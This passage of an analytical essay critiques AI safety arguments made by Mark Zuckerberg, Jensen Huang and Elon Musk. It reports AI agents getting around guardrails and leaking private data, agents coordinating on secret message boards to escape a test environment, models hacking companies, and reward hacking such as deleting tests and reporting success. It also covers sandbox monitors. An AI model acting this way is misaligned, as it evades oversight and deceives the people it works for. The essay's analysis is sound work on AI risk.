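But deciding whose goals an AI should serve is a different problem from getting it to pursue any goal in the way people meant. Russell's coffee robot has exactly the goal its user gave it, and it still disables a bystander. An unsigned critique, *Zuckerberg’s Superintelligence Memo*, similarly argues that variety among agents does not prevent an agent from pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody approved. Muse provided a small example in the week of its launch. According to an internal post seen by Katie Paul of Reuters, when asked to identify toys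 in pictures of a child's birthday party, the agent got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos.

The narrow definition also leaves out everyone except the user. A fraudster's perfectly obedient agent would be well aligned in Zuckerberg's sense unless it broke the legal and safety limits, which he mentions but does not describe. When a model runs on Meta's computers, Meta will often choose those limits, so the product will still reflect some of the company's values. A critic in Tech Policy Press argues that people who get their support from private agents may gradually stop supporting one another.

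### What customers can see

The incentive argument works well for faults that customers notice. Someone whose agent books the wrong flight will try another agent, so a company has reason to fix such errors even if it does not believe AI could cause human extinction. Commercial pressure probably leads companies to fund a good deal of useful alignment work.

Market pressure works less well for rare faults. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks, and each user gives it ten tasks a day. Fewer than 4% of users would encounter the fault in a year, and the rest might recommend the agent. With 10 million users, the agent would still do serious harm about 1,000 times a day. A rival whose agent failed half as often would have trouble proving it.

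Customers have even less chance of spotting misbehaviour that an AI system hides. The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, answered Zuckerberg in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He cites reports that OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards, used them to coordinate hacking their way out of a test environment, and rebuilt them after the company deleted them. OpenAI had far better access to those agents than the user of a phone app will have.

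Many of the people an AI might harm are not its customers. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. The hacked companies had not chosen those models, so they could not punish the developers by switching to another.

In the essay, Zuckerberg goes further and argues that people will not trust an agent that works against them, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, the industry will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But Facebook also attracted billions of users, and yet, as Newton points out, New Mexico has designated Meta a public nuisance over the dangers its platforms pose to children. Russell Brandom of TechCrunch, quoted in The Week's *Meta* (2026), considers Facebook's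 harmful effects a central reason why people are anxious about AI. People may keep using a product they distrust because it is free or their friends use it. An agent that has learned someone's habits and handles their email could be even harder to give up.

Meta changed how teenagers could use its chatbots only after reporters and a regulator had found a problem, which gives some idea of what forces a company to change. After reports of inappropriate exchanges with minors, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into Meta and six other companies. Fortune (2026) credits this pressure with pushing Meta to introduce parental controls and later to pause teenagers' access to its AI characters.

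Zuckerberg's best answer to all this is independent evaluators. They could test an agent on millions of tasks, look for concealed behaviour and publish failure rates that customers could compare. He says he wants more of these evaluators, but he would let each lab decide which ones to invite and what to show them, and customers can compare only the results that the labs let them read.

### How much liability can deter

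A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, even if regulators don't know in advance how to make AI safe. This incentive can be strong for large companies and ordinary harms. Newton reports that four US states are seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties from Meta over child safety failures. Will Oremus of The Atlantic, also quoted in The Week, calls Meta a $1.5 trillion company, so a full award would take nearly all of its value. But the states made this demand long after Meta's products had reached billions of people.

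Liability deters less when the possible harm is greater than the company's worth, because a company cannot pay more than it has. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and its developer is worth $2 trillion.

- The expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion.
- The developer's expected liability is at most 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion.

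A $50 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth the money to society, but it would leave shareholders $30 billion worse off. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Steven Shavell's 1986 article of that name showed that parties who cannot pay in full for the harm they may cause have too little reason to take care.

Even $20 billion is generous, because victims may not always be able to trace the harm to the developer and win in court. A start-up worth $1 billion would run out of money to pay damages much sooner than Meta would. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Governments could reduce the gap between the harm and what developers would pay by requiring them to carry insurance or meet safety standards before release. But Zuckerberg offers liability as a reason to let each lab set its own pace of development.

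### The delay of Muse

Zuckerberg's main evidence that a lab can act alone is Meta's own conduct. He writes that Meta delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking everyone else to do the same. The dates support him. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Paul that the company put off the release in April, and Muse came out in the United States on 8 September. Meta's protections include a second agent that watches what Muse plans to do and sometimes makes it ask for permission.

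Safety may not have been the only reason for the wait, and Meta may well have wanted a better product too. Shah said the extra work had allowed Muse to reach "the minimum bar" for release, and according to NDTV that bar covered the model's performance as well as safety, security and privacy. At the start of July, Zuckerberg told employees that AI agent development had not sped up as expected over the previous four months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta’s agentic AI efforts aren’t progressing as fast* (2026).

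The delay did not fix every problem. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts from the months after the launch. One employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it sent him the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default.

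Meta calls these isolated incidents and says it has dealt with the problem. It says the AI invented most of the messages that seemed to belong to other people (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*). Reuters could not establish whether Muse had sent anyone's confidential data to a stranger (男子ハック, 2026, *Meta「Muse」で情報漏洩の懸念。他人のものに見える口座残高を通知か*). A spokesperson pointed out that employees test versions of Muse that the public does not have (Сизов, 2026, *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані*). These are fair replies, and staff testing is meant to find faults. But people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times before Reuters published the posts, so customers had been choosing it without information that Meta's employees had.

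Delaying a product is also different from slowing the development of AI. A company that postpones an app loses some months of sales. The leaders who called for a slower pace mainly worried about training ever more capable models, and Zuckerberg does not say that Meta stopped training such models while it worked on Muse.

OpenAI's behaviour supports Zuckerberg's case better. In August it suspected that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, and it paused whatever internal work with the model did not meet stricter security rules. It did this without waiting for its competitors, which shows that a lab can slow down alone, at least for a while.

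Zuckerberg himself gives a reason in his essay why such restraint might not last. He writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and that a lab which holds back from self-improvement will inevitably fall behind. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not stopping alone, and other executives want an agreement because of this problem. Some people at Meta seem to want one too. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop a framework for slowing AI development, and Newton found Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, among the signatories.

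Zuckerberg warns that slowing American releases by even a month could help China, but accepts that taking longer may be safer if American labs lead by more than a few months. He also writes that labs should "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour. But he names no test result or incident that would make Meta stop, which the unsigned critique describes as the essay's most important omission.

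### A superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg illustrates the balance-of-power argument with a thought experiment about lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford better help. He applies the same reasoning to business and hacking. One person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to find and fix weaknesses everywhere.

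Zuckerberg is right that concentrated AI power is dangerous, and even Newton calls the prospect "terrifying". A company that kept a superintelligence to itself could gain enormous influence over markets and governments, and outsiders might know little about what it was doing. Zuckerberg considers this the most dangerous course a leading lab could take, even in the name of safety.

Spreading the technology is not always enough to create a balance. The lawyers check each other because a court has rules and a judge, and each side gets to answer the other. Newton compares superintelligence to the dragons in the TV series *House of the Dragon*. A single ruling house used them to impose a brutal peace, but when two sides had them, they fought a ruinous civil war. The plot isn't evidence about AI, but real balances of power have also broken down into wars.

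Giving everyone access may not give everyone equal power. Meta plans to offer free versions and sell additional computing power through an auction, and Muse already has subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. PPC Land observes that Zuckerberg never discusses a world in which access is broad but unequal. In his example, the litigant who could buy more computing power might still have the better lawyer.

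Billions of agents would not necessarily provide billions of independent checks. If most of them ran on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all at once, and agents with the same flaw would be poor at catching it in each other. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if that AI were fully open source. Zuckerberg partly answers this by hoping for several leading labs whose models have different values. Even then, the agents would have to compete to keep each other in check, and OpenAI's message boards suggest that they may sometimes cooperate against the people supervising them.

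Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, raised a more basic objection after the recent hacks. He asked why Meta thought it, or anyone, could control something far smarter and faster than people. A balance among superintelligent systems might stop any one from dominating the others but still leave people with little say.

### Open weights and misuse

Zuckerberg laid out much of his case for open models in 2024. Time reported that he distinguished unintentional harm from deliberate misuse. He thought openness would reduce unintentional harm because more people could examine a system and improve it. He expected governments and large companies to counter misuse, since they would have more computing power than criminals and could use it to police them. He repeated the second argument in 2026, adding that defenders will sometimes have better models too.

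The argument is fairly convincing for computer security. Defenders can use a model to find a weakness, fix it and send the repair to every machine that needs it. In the essay, Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, which relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities after its security incident. Lane agrees with him on this point, saying that shared access to open-source AI helps protect systems such as those used for voting from AI-assisted hacking. Zuckerberg can also reply that foreign labs already publish strong open models, so an American company that withheld its own might do little to stop criminals.

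Biology is a harder case for his argument. Human bodies can't be patched like software, and a vaccine takes time to develop, make and deliver. Suppose that one person in ten million wanted to cause mass death and that a widely available model could help. Among a billion users there would be 100 such people. If the authorities stopped 99 of them, one would still succeed, even if all the other users were peaceful.

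Zuckerberg says he approaches this risk with humility. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants governments to approve new treatments faster and to control dangerous materials, which he thinks are easier to regulate than knowledge. Both ideas are sensible and would help even against attackers who don't use AI. He adds that labs should keep reducing biological risks and that society should change its strategy if harmful examples appear.

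Newton replies that this offers no protection against a harm from which people cannot recover and try again, such as an engineered pandemic. Open weights make the problem worse, because a developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Zuckerberg also wants labs to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. Meta could do that for models it runs on its own computers, but it cannot see what someone does with Muse Glimmer on a laptop.

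Some critics doubt Zuckerberg's sincerity. Dave Lee of Bloomberg thinks Meta lacks a powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one, and Meta's move towards private models in 2025 partly supports this view. Whatever his motive, the case for openness is stronger for small models and for computer security than for a system that could help design a disease. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter allowed for that distinction, and his promise to release "some" models may still allow for it.

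### Self-improvement and who decides

Zuckerberg sees that recursive self-improvement could destroy the balance he wants. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power. His solution is for Meta and like-minded companies to build so much computing capacity that they can stay competitive in self-improvement while using the "significant majority" of it to serve people.

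His own number shows why this plan is weak. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, gives 80 to its users' agents and 20 to a self-improving system, and that system becomes 100 times as efficient. The system now has the equivalent of 2,000 units, while the users' agents have 80. The company could restore the balance by giving the same improvements to the users' agents, which would raise their total to 8,000. But the system would have to share its best ideas, and the company would have to install them before the system got further ahead.

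The pledge is also hard to check. Zuckerberg gives no figure for "significant majority" and does not say whether choosing adverts for Instagram counts as serving people. Meta expects to spend more than $130 billion this year on AI chips and other infrastructure, so even a small share could pay for a great deal of self-improvement. He makes no comparable promise about alignment research.

Zuckerberg writes that a self-improving system would "by definition" be directing and advancing its own goals. He adds that this need not be harmful, even if many people do not share those goals, as long as people hold most of the power. Most alignment researchers would see an AI with its own goals as the problem they are trying to prevent. Zuckerberg himself doubts that anyone can rely on a superintelligence not directed by people to be benevolent, so his case depends heavily on people keeping most of the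 power.

His main concession on governance is to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He says no one, including himself, should decide alone. He would also give the government early versions of models during training so it could repair critical systems before release, but would not normally make companies wait for its approval. The board's new power could matter if Zuckerberg wanted to release a model that failed the criteria, but he controls the company and can replace directors who refuse. He does not specify the criteria in the essay.

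## Jensen Huang and other chief executives who object to safety warnings

Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, opposes a coordinated slowdown, as Zuckerberg does, but he also dismisses the fear of extinction. Nvidia designs the chips on which most leading companies train and run their AI, and demand for them has made it the most valuable company in the world. Much of Huang's criticism concerns Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, is an Nvidia customer.

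### From "extremely unlikely" to "0%"

In June 2025, at VivaTech in Paris, a questioner asked Huang about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang replied that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, Nolan reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (2025). Huang said Amodei thinks AI is so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. He said that people who want safe AI should develop it openly: "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe."

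Huang dismissed the risk of extinction more strongly over the next year. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI takeover was "extremely unlikely", as Ticong (2025) reports in *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*. In July 2026 he told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Later that month Huang told CBS News that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030.

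Some of Huang's other remarks were milder. President Trump phoned him onstage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, to call AI fears a hoax. Huang did not repeat the word, and he said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). He then told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can, regardless of anyone else. The two statements are consistent if he means that a company should slow down when its own product is not ready, but not because a rival or a government wants it to. He also called concerns about AI safety legitimate in the CBS interview.

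Huang says the people who warn of extinction are unscientific. On Ezra Klein's podcast he attacked Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Scribner (2026) notes in *Enough predictions* that Hinton has admitted such figures amount to a "wild guess". But if the evidence is too weak to support 10%, it is also too weak to support Huang's figure of zero, which does not cover the years after 2030.

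He told Klein that the record of "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to destroy humanity, was "literally horrible". Anyone who checks a prediction of extinction will find that it has not come true, because nobody would be around to check a correct one. Smaller predictions are a fairer test. Researchers had warned for years that capable agents might get out of their test environments, and OpenAI's did in July.

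### Fear, investment and regulation

Huang set out his main argument on the No Priors podcast in January 2026. He thinks AI becomes safer as it becomes more capable, and that improving it takes investment. In his view, warnings leave AI less safe because they frighten investors away. According to PC Gamer, he admitted that doomers say "a lot of very sensible things" but complained that 90% of the messaging was about doom.

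Investors do not seem very frightened. Two months later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion and that companies were building such infrastructure all over the world. He also said that doom talk sometimes helps people "with their fundraising". Warnings could attract money to Anthropic while driving it away from smaller firms, but Huang would need figures for both effects to show that the net effect on safety is negative.

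Huang also worries that fear will slow the use of AI. He told Stratechery that Europe invented much of the technology of the last industrial revolution and then fell behind because America made better use of it. He told Klein that frightened young people might not bother with college. These effects could do serious harm, but mostly to prosperity, and adopting AI quickly does not by itself make it safer.

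Huang also questions the motives of the chief executives who give warnings. On No Priors he called their intentions "deeply conflicted", Windows Central reports, and asked why they were urging governments to pass rules that would suffocate start-ups. When the host asked whether their aim was regulatory capture, he said he did not know. By July he was telling Axios that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". In September he told CBS that they actually wanted relief from existing laws, Hong reports.

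A company could want both, for example if a weak new federal rule replaced stricter liability. Huang may also have been thinking of antitrust law, since competitors who agree to slow down could break it. But his claim about start-ups doesn't fit the public record well. Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, whose main duties fall only on large developers. OpenAI says it supports mandatory national safety requirements as well as state laws. Restrictions on open-weight models would support Huang's claim better, because many small companies build on those models.

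### Which failures shrink as models improve

Huang's claim that capability brings safety is partly right. He said on No Priors, according to Wccftech, that the first part of a product's safety is that "it performed as advertised". He compared AI to a car, which has to work properly before anyone worries about its use as a missile.

Huang's best example is hallucination, in which a model invents facts. He told Stratechery that developers reduced it by having models search for information, reason through problems and reflect on their answers. A chatbot that invents the dose of a medicine is dangerous because it is incompetent, so a more competent one will be safer. The same is true of an agent that misreads an instruction or writes faulty code.

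Misuse is different, because a model that is better at chemistry is also more useful to a poisoner. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of language models and found that scores on many supposed safety tests, including one of truthfulness, rose with general ability, as did knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Huang's car comparison leaves this out, since a new car is about as dangerous in a murderer's hands as last year's, but a new AI model may be much more dangerous than the one before.

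Greater ability can also make things worse when developers give a system the wrong objective. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In one experiment, an AI controlled some of the cars in a simulated motorway junction. The researchers wanted shorter journeys but rewarded the AI for a higher average speed. A small network let its cars join the motorway normally. A larger network earned more reward by holding its cars back, which let the traffic already on the motorway move faster but made the average journey much longer.

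Even a better-behaved model can cause more trouble if it is more capable. Suppose developers run two models 10,000 times each in a sandbox.

- The weaker model tries to break out in 2% of runs and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, so it escapes twice.
- The stronger model tries in only 1% of runs but succeeds in half its attempts, so it escapes 50 times.

The developers have halved the number of attempts, but there are 25 times as many escapes. To keep escapes from rising, they would have to improve the model's behaviour or the sandbox as quickly as the model gets better at hacking.

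Nvidia now sells tools for containing AI agents. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) describes the company's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched on 28 September. One part, OpenShell, isolates agents and restricts their access to files, networks and passwords. Another, Sentry, monitors agents from separate hardware and can stop one within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if OpenAI had been using it.

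That may be true, and faster chips probably help such monitors. But a developer has to decide to buy and use them, which means spending money on safety separately from making the model more capable. Huang seems to accept this. In the press release he called for faster progress in AI safety, and he told CBS that companies should devote engineers to safety and verification. His claim is therefore much more convincing if it means only that spending on capability also fixes some safety problems.

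He told a G20 event in September that cars had become safer as the technology advanced, and that governments should regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm. Cars became safer largely because of seat belts, airbags and bodies that absorb a crash, while more powerful engines contributed little. Regulation also helped, as the US government has required seat belts in new cars since 1968.

### The reply, and who gains

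Amodei answered Huang's criticism on the Big Technology podcast in July 2025. He called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" to say that he wanted to control the industry because he trusted only himself to build AI safely. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei also spoke of his father, who died in 2006 of an illness that doctors learned to cure in most cases a few years later. He said this was why he wanted AI's benefits quickly and became angry when people called him a doomer. He also called the argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense". Anthropic added that Amodei had called for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too.

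Huang and Amodei met again at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026. Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his warnings, and he replied that it was important to be honest, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman accepts that safety measures are expensive but thinks they are worth it, and has written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

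Huang has a financial interest in the argument, because Nvidia sells more chips when AI grows quickly under few restrictions. Anthropic also supports strong export controls on chips, which limit Nvidia's sales in China. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios for *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine optimist. That seems fair, since Huang might avoid insulting Anthropic and OpenAI, both major Nvidia customers, if he cared only about sales.

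Huang's accusations can be turned against him. On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and asked what better way there was to create demand "than to create a problem". Nvidia launched its own agent security platform 18 days later.

Companies that issue warnings may also benefit from them. Gizmodo argues that talk of enormous risks makes a product seem very powerful and suggests that its maker should stay in charge of it. But a slowdown would reduce sales at Anthropic and OpenAI as well, and a marketing motive does not explain why Coxon quit his job.

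### How many other executives agree

Few heads of large American AI companies have objected to safety warnings as strongly as Huang. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) compared the positions of eight leaders for the Associated Press. Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported some form of coordinated slowdown, while Huang and Zuckerberg opposed one. Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft shared the concern about safety but objected to parts of what the AI labs were doing.

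Andrew Feldman, who runs Cerebras, a smaller maker of AI chips, is probably the closest to Huang among other chief executives. In October 2026 he complained that predictions of disaster were drowning out AI's benefits, such as better treatments for cancer, and said that some industry leaders should speak more carefully. He criticized the people giving the warnings and their tone, but accepted that bad people could misuse powerful technology. He also did not share Huang's opposition to new laws: "We have to be thoughtful about it. We have to regulate it reasonably." Mullick (2026) notes in *Cerebras CEO pushes back on AI doomsday fears* that Cerebras also profits from the growth of AI and that OpenAI is one of its customers.

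Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, objects mainly to who would control the remedy. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and said AI was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. But he said the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and wanted other companies, countries and universities to take part. Microsoft would benefit from that arrangement, since it develops its own models and would not want Anthropic and OpenAI to set the rules for everyone.

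Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, criticises Anthropic's methods. He thinks that treating Claude as if it were human makes the risks worse. He acknowledges those risks, and has called the control of something more intelligent than all of humanity "an immense challenge". His division competes with Anthropic, so he has a commercial reason to criticise its approach, though his objection could still be correct.

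Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and businesses, sounds less opposed to safety warnings than Huang, despite his company's enthusiasm for AI. According to The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026), he said that technology leaders share responsibility for AI's known dangers and that the public would not accept separate rules for them.

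Executives' opposition to a slowdown seems to depend on what their companies sell at least as much as on their views about extinction. In *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, Martindale (2026) found that Western developers of frontier models favoured restraint, while supporters of open-weight models were much less keen. He also listed Huang, Trump and the Chinese authorities among those dismissing the warnings as fearmongering. Even so, the executives at the White House lunch agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety, which Zuckerberg had drafted and Huang had urged the AI labs to support.

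## Elon Musk's claim that a truth-seeking AI is a safe AI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 even though he shares the fears of human extinction that LeCun calls science fiction. He has been warning about AI for longer than most of the people who now run AI companies. In 2014 he compared building it to summoning a demon (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*). In the spring of 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, he repeated over two days of testimony that AI could kill everyone. On the third day the judge stopped him because extinction was outside the scope of the case, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026).

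In August 2026, Musk reportedly told the staff of Cursor that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. SpaceX, his rocket company, also owns xAI and had bought Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, for $60 billion. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) describes the meeting, relying on a report in The Information.

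Landymore objects that if nobody can control the machine, it should not matter who builds it first. But it could matter if the builder can choose its values before losing control of it, as Musk seems to think. In a 2026 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be foolish to expect people to keep control once there was a million times more machine intelligence than human, but that developers could try to give AI the right values. His case for going first therefore depends on knowing which values to choose, and he would choose a devotion to truth.

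### Musk's changing remedies

Musk's view of who should restrain AI developers has changed more than his view of the danger. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to slow down. That November he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that regulation would be annoying but that "having a referee is a good thing", as Seal (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*. By July 2026 he wanted competitors to do most of the oversight. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he proposed giving rivals a week or two with each new model before release. The government would act only if a company ignored a problem its rivals had found, because Musk doubts that officials understand the technology well enough to judge.

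凤凰网 reports that he repeated the proposal at the All-In Summit in September and included China's leading AI companies in it. Rival engineers would know where to look for faults and would want to find them. But they would also gain from delaying a competitor's product, and a week or two may be too short to find rare behaviour. Six companies already share information about vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, but xAI is not a member.

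That month Musk also reposted Amodei's essay on slowing AI and commented, "Dario is right". Wheatley (2026) counted him as a supporter in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, but Musk later explained that he agreed about the danger but not with the whole plan. At the summit he mocked people at OpenAI and Anthropic for talking of a 10% chance of annihilation while asking investors how many shares they would like. The joke also applies to Musk, who had raised similar fears in court and decided to sell shares in SpaceX.

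In July 2023 Musk said he had warned senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence could take power from the Communist Party. The South China Morning Post reported that he thought the argument had "resonated" because no government wants a machine to unseat it.

### From TruthGPT to a mission statement

Musk first presented truth as a safety measure in April 2023, in an interview with Tucker Carlson on Fox News. Gizmodo reported that he accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie", by which he meant training ChatGPT to be politically correct. He said he would build an alternative called TruthGPT. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would probably not wipe people out, because they are "an interesting part of the universe" (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*).

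Musk had registered the company a month earlier, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). When xAI launched in July, he had dropped the name TruthGPT but kept the idea. He said that the company, whose chatbot is called Grok, would build a good artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, whose purpose was to understand the universe. The safety framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June gives the company's mission as understanding the universe "through maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI".

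Musk's argument, assembled from these statements and the Patel interview, has four steps:

1. An AI that developers train to say false things will learn to deceive people, or will act on beliefs that contradict each other.
2. An AI that seeks the truth about the universe will be curious about everything in it.
3. A curious AI will find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them.
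4. It will therefore keep humanity alive and want to see it prosper.

At xAI's launch, Musk said this was the best idea he could come up with, and he told Patel that it offered "only probabilities".

### Whether lying makes an AI dangerous

Musk illustrates the first step of his argument with HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As he tells the story, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith and to keep them from learning what it was. HAL worked out that it could obey both orders by killing the astronauts and taking their bodies there. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie.

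Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads the story differently in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He thinks HAL did what its makers asked for instead of what they wanted, which can happen even when there is no secret to keep. For example, an order to reach the monolith using as little oxygen as possible would also give HAL a reason to kill the astronauts.

The first step of Musk's argument is still partly right. A developer who rewards a model for saying things that its own evidence contradicts gives it practice in deception, and nobody can be sure that it will deceive only on the subjects the developer intended. But much of what Musk calls political correctness is refusal or caution, and a chatbot can decline to discuss a subject such as abortion without lying about it.

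Patel pointed out that politics makes up little of a model's training. Most of the computing power goes into rewarding the model for solving problems, and it can earn rewards by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that writes code might delete the test its code was supposed to pass, then report success.

Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", because a rocket designed on false physics will blow up. Patel replied that an AI could respect the laws of physics and still deceive people about what it had done. A new engine might work perfectly on its first flight but wear out twice as fast as the AI had reported, and engineers might install it in a hundred rockets before they found out. Musk then said that developers need tools to look inside a model and trace the source of a mistake or attempted deception. He said xAI was working on such tools and praised Anthropic's.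 Such tools would probably help, but they would be just as useful for an AI with some other purpose.

### Knowing facts and wanting things

The second step moves from what an AI knows to what it wants. The usual objection is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a doctor and a poisoner may know the same facts about arsenic. Learning more about it will make each of them more skilled, but it need not change what either wants to do.

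People can seek truth as a means or as an end. *Maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on an AI forum, contrasts someone who wants facts to make useful predictions with a child who simply loves dinosaurs. Rewarding an AI for correct answers will not reliably produce the child's kind of interest, since an AI that wanted the reward for some other purpose would give the same answers. An AI can also, like a good spy, be careful about the truth in its own reasoning and lie to everybody else.

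Patel raised the same problem with historical examples. Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, so they must have cared about truth in physics, but few people would want them to have become ever more powerful. Musk replied that scientists stuck in such a system need not believe in it. He mentioned Wernher von Braun, whom the Nazis arrested for preferring to go to the moon. But von Braun built their V-2 rockets, and thousands of prisoners died in the factories that produced them. If Grok resembled him, it would do excellent technical work for whoever was in charge.

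The orthogonality thesis cannot show that a truth-seeking AI would be dangerous, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones training usually produces. Some philosophers also think that a mind that fully understood moral truths would act on them. Musk does not make this argument. He said in 2023 that he wanted to avoid programming morality into an AI because somebody would have to decide "whose morality".

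In the Patel interview Musk partly avoids the objection, because he wants to make understanding the universe Grok's mission, which means choosing a goal for it instead of expecting one to emerge from the facts. But he then has the same difficulty as everyone else in installing that goal. The blogger Scott Alexander explains why in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Developers cannot write a goal into a neural network as they would write a line in a text file. They reward some behaviour and punish other behaviour, and many different goals would fit the same pattern of rewards.

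In Alexander's example, a company rewards an AI for acting curious, and the AI uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to love discovery. It may instead have learned to want certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve by destroying the solar system. Or it may have learned to seek complexity, in which case it might prefer random noise to people.

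The preference for noise has a basis in information theory. A page of 2,000 random letters and spaces contains about 9,500 bits of information, because each of the 27 symbols is equally likely to come next. A page of English of the same length contains roughly 2,000 bits, because readers can often guess the next letter. If information content is the measure of interest, the random page is more than four times as interesting as the English one.

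Yuri Burda and colleagues found something similar in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They rewarded AI systems only for reaching situations they could not predict, and the systems learned to play many video games quite well. But when the researchers put a television in a maze and let the AI change channels at random, it took much longer to learn to reach the end because the television kept surprising it. These systems were tiny compared with Grok, and researchers have since found better ways to define curiosity, but none guarantees an interest in people.

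### More interesting than rocks

Musk supports the third step by comparing Earth with Mars, which he loves but considers "kind of boring" because it is mostly rocks. Humanity is easily more interesting than rocks. But a superintelligence could also use the same matter and energy to make things that do not exist yet. Patel asked why it would not find those more interesting than people.

Musk answered that a larger number of identical robots would not be very interesting. Mowshowitz replies that the AI could make them different from each other. Musk also answered that wiping out humanity would gain the AI very little and would destroy information about how people might develop.

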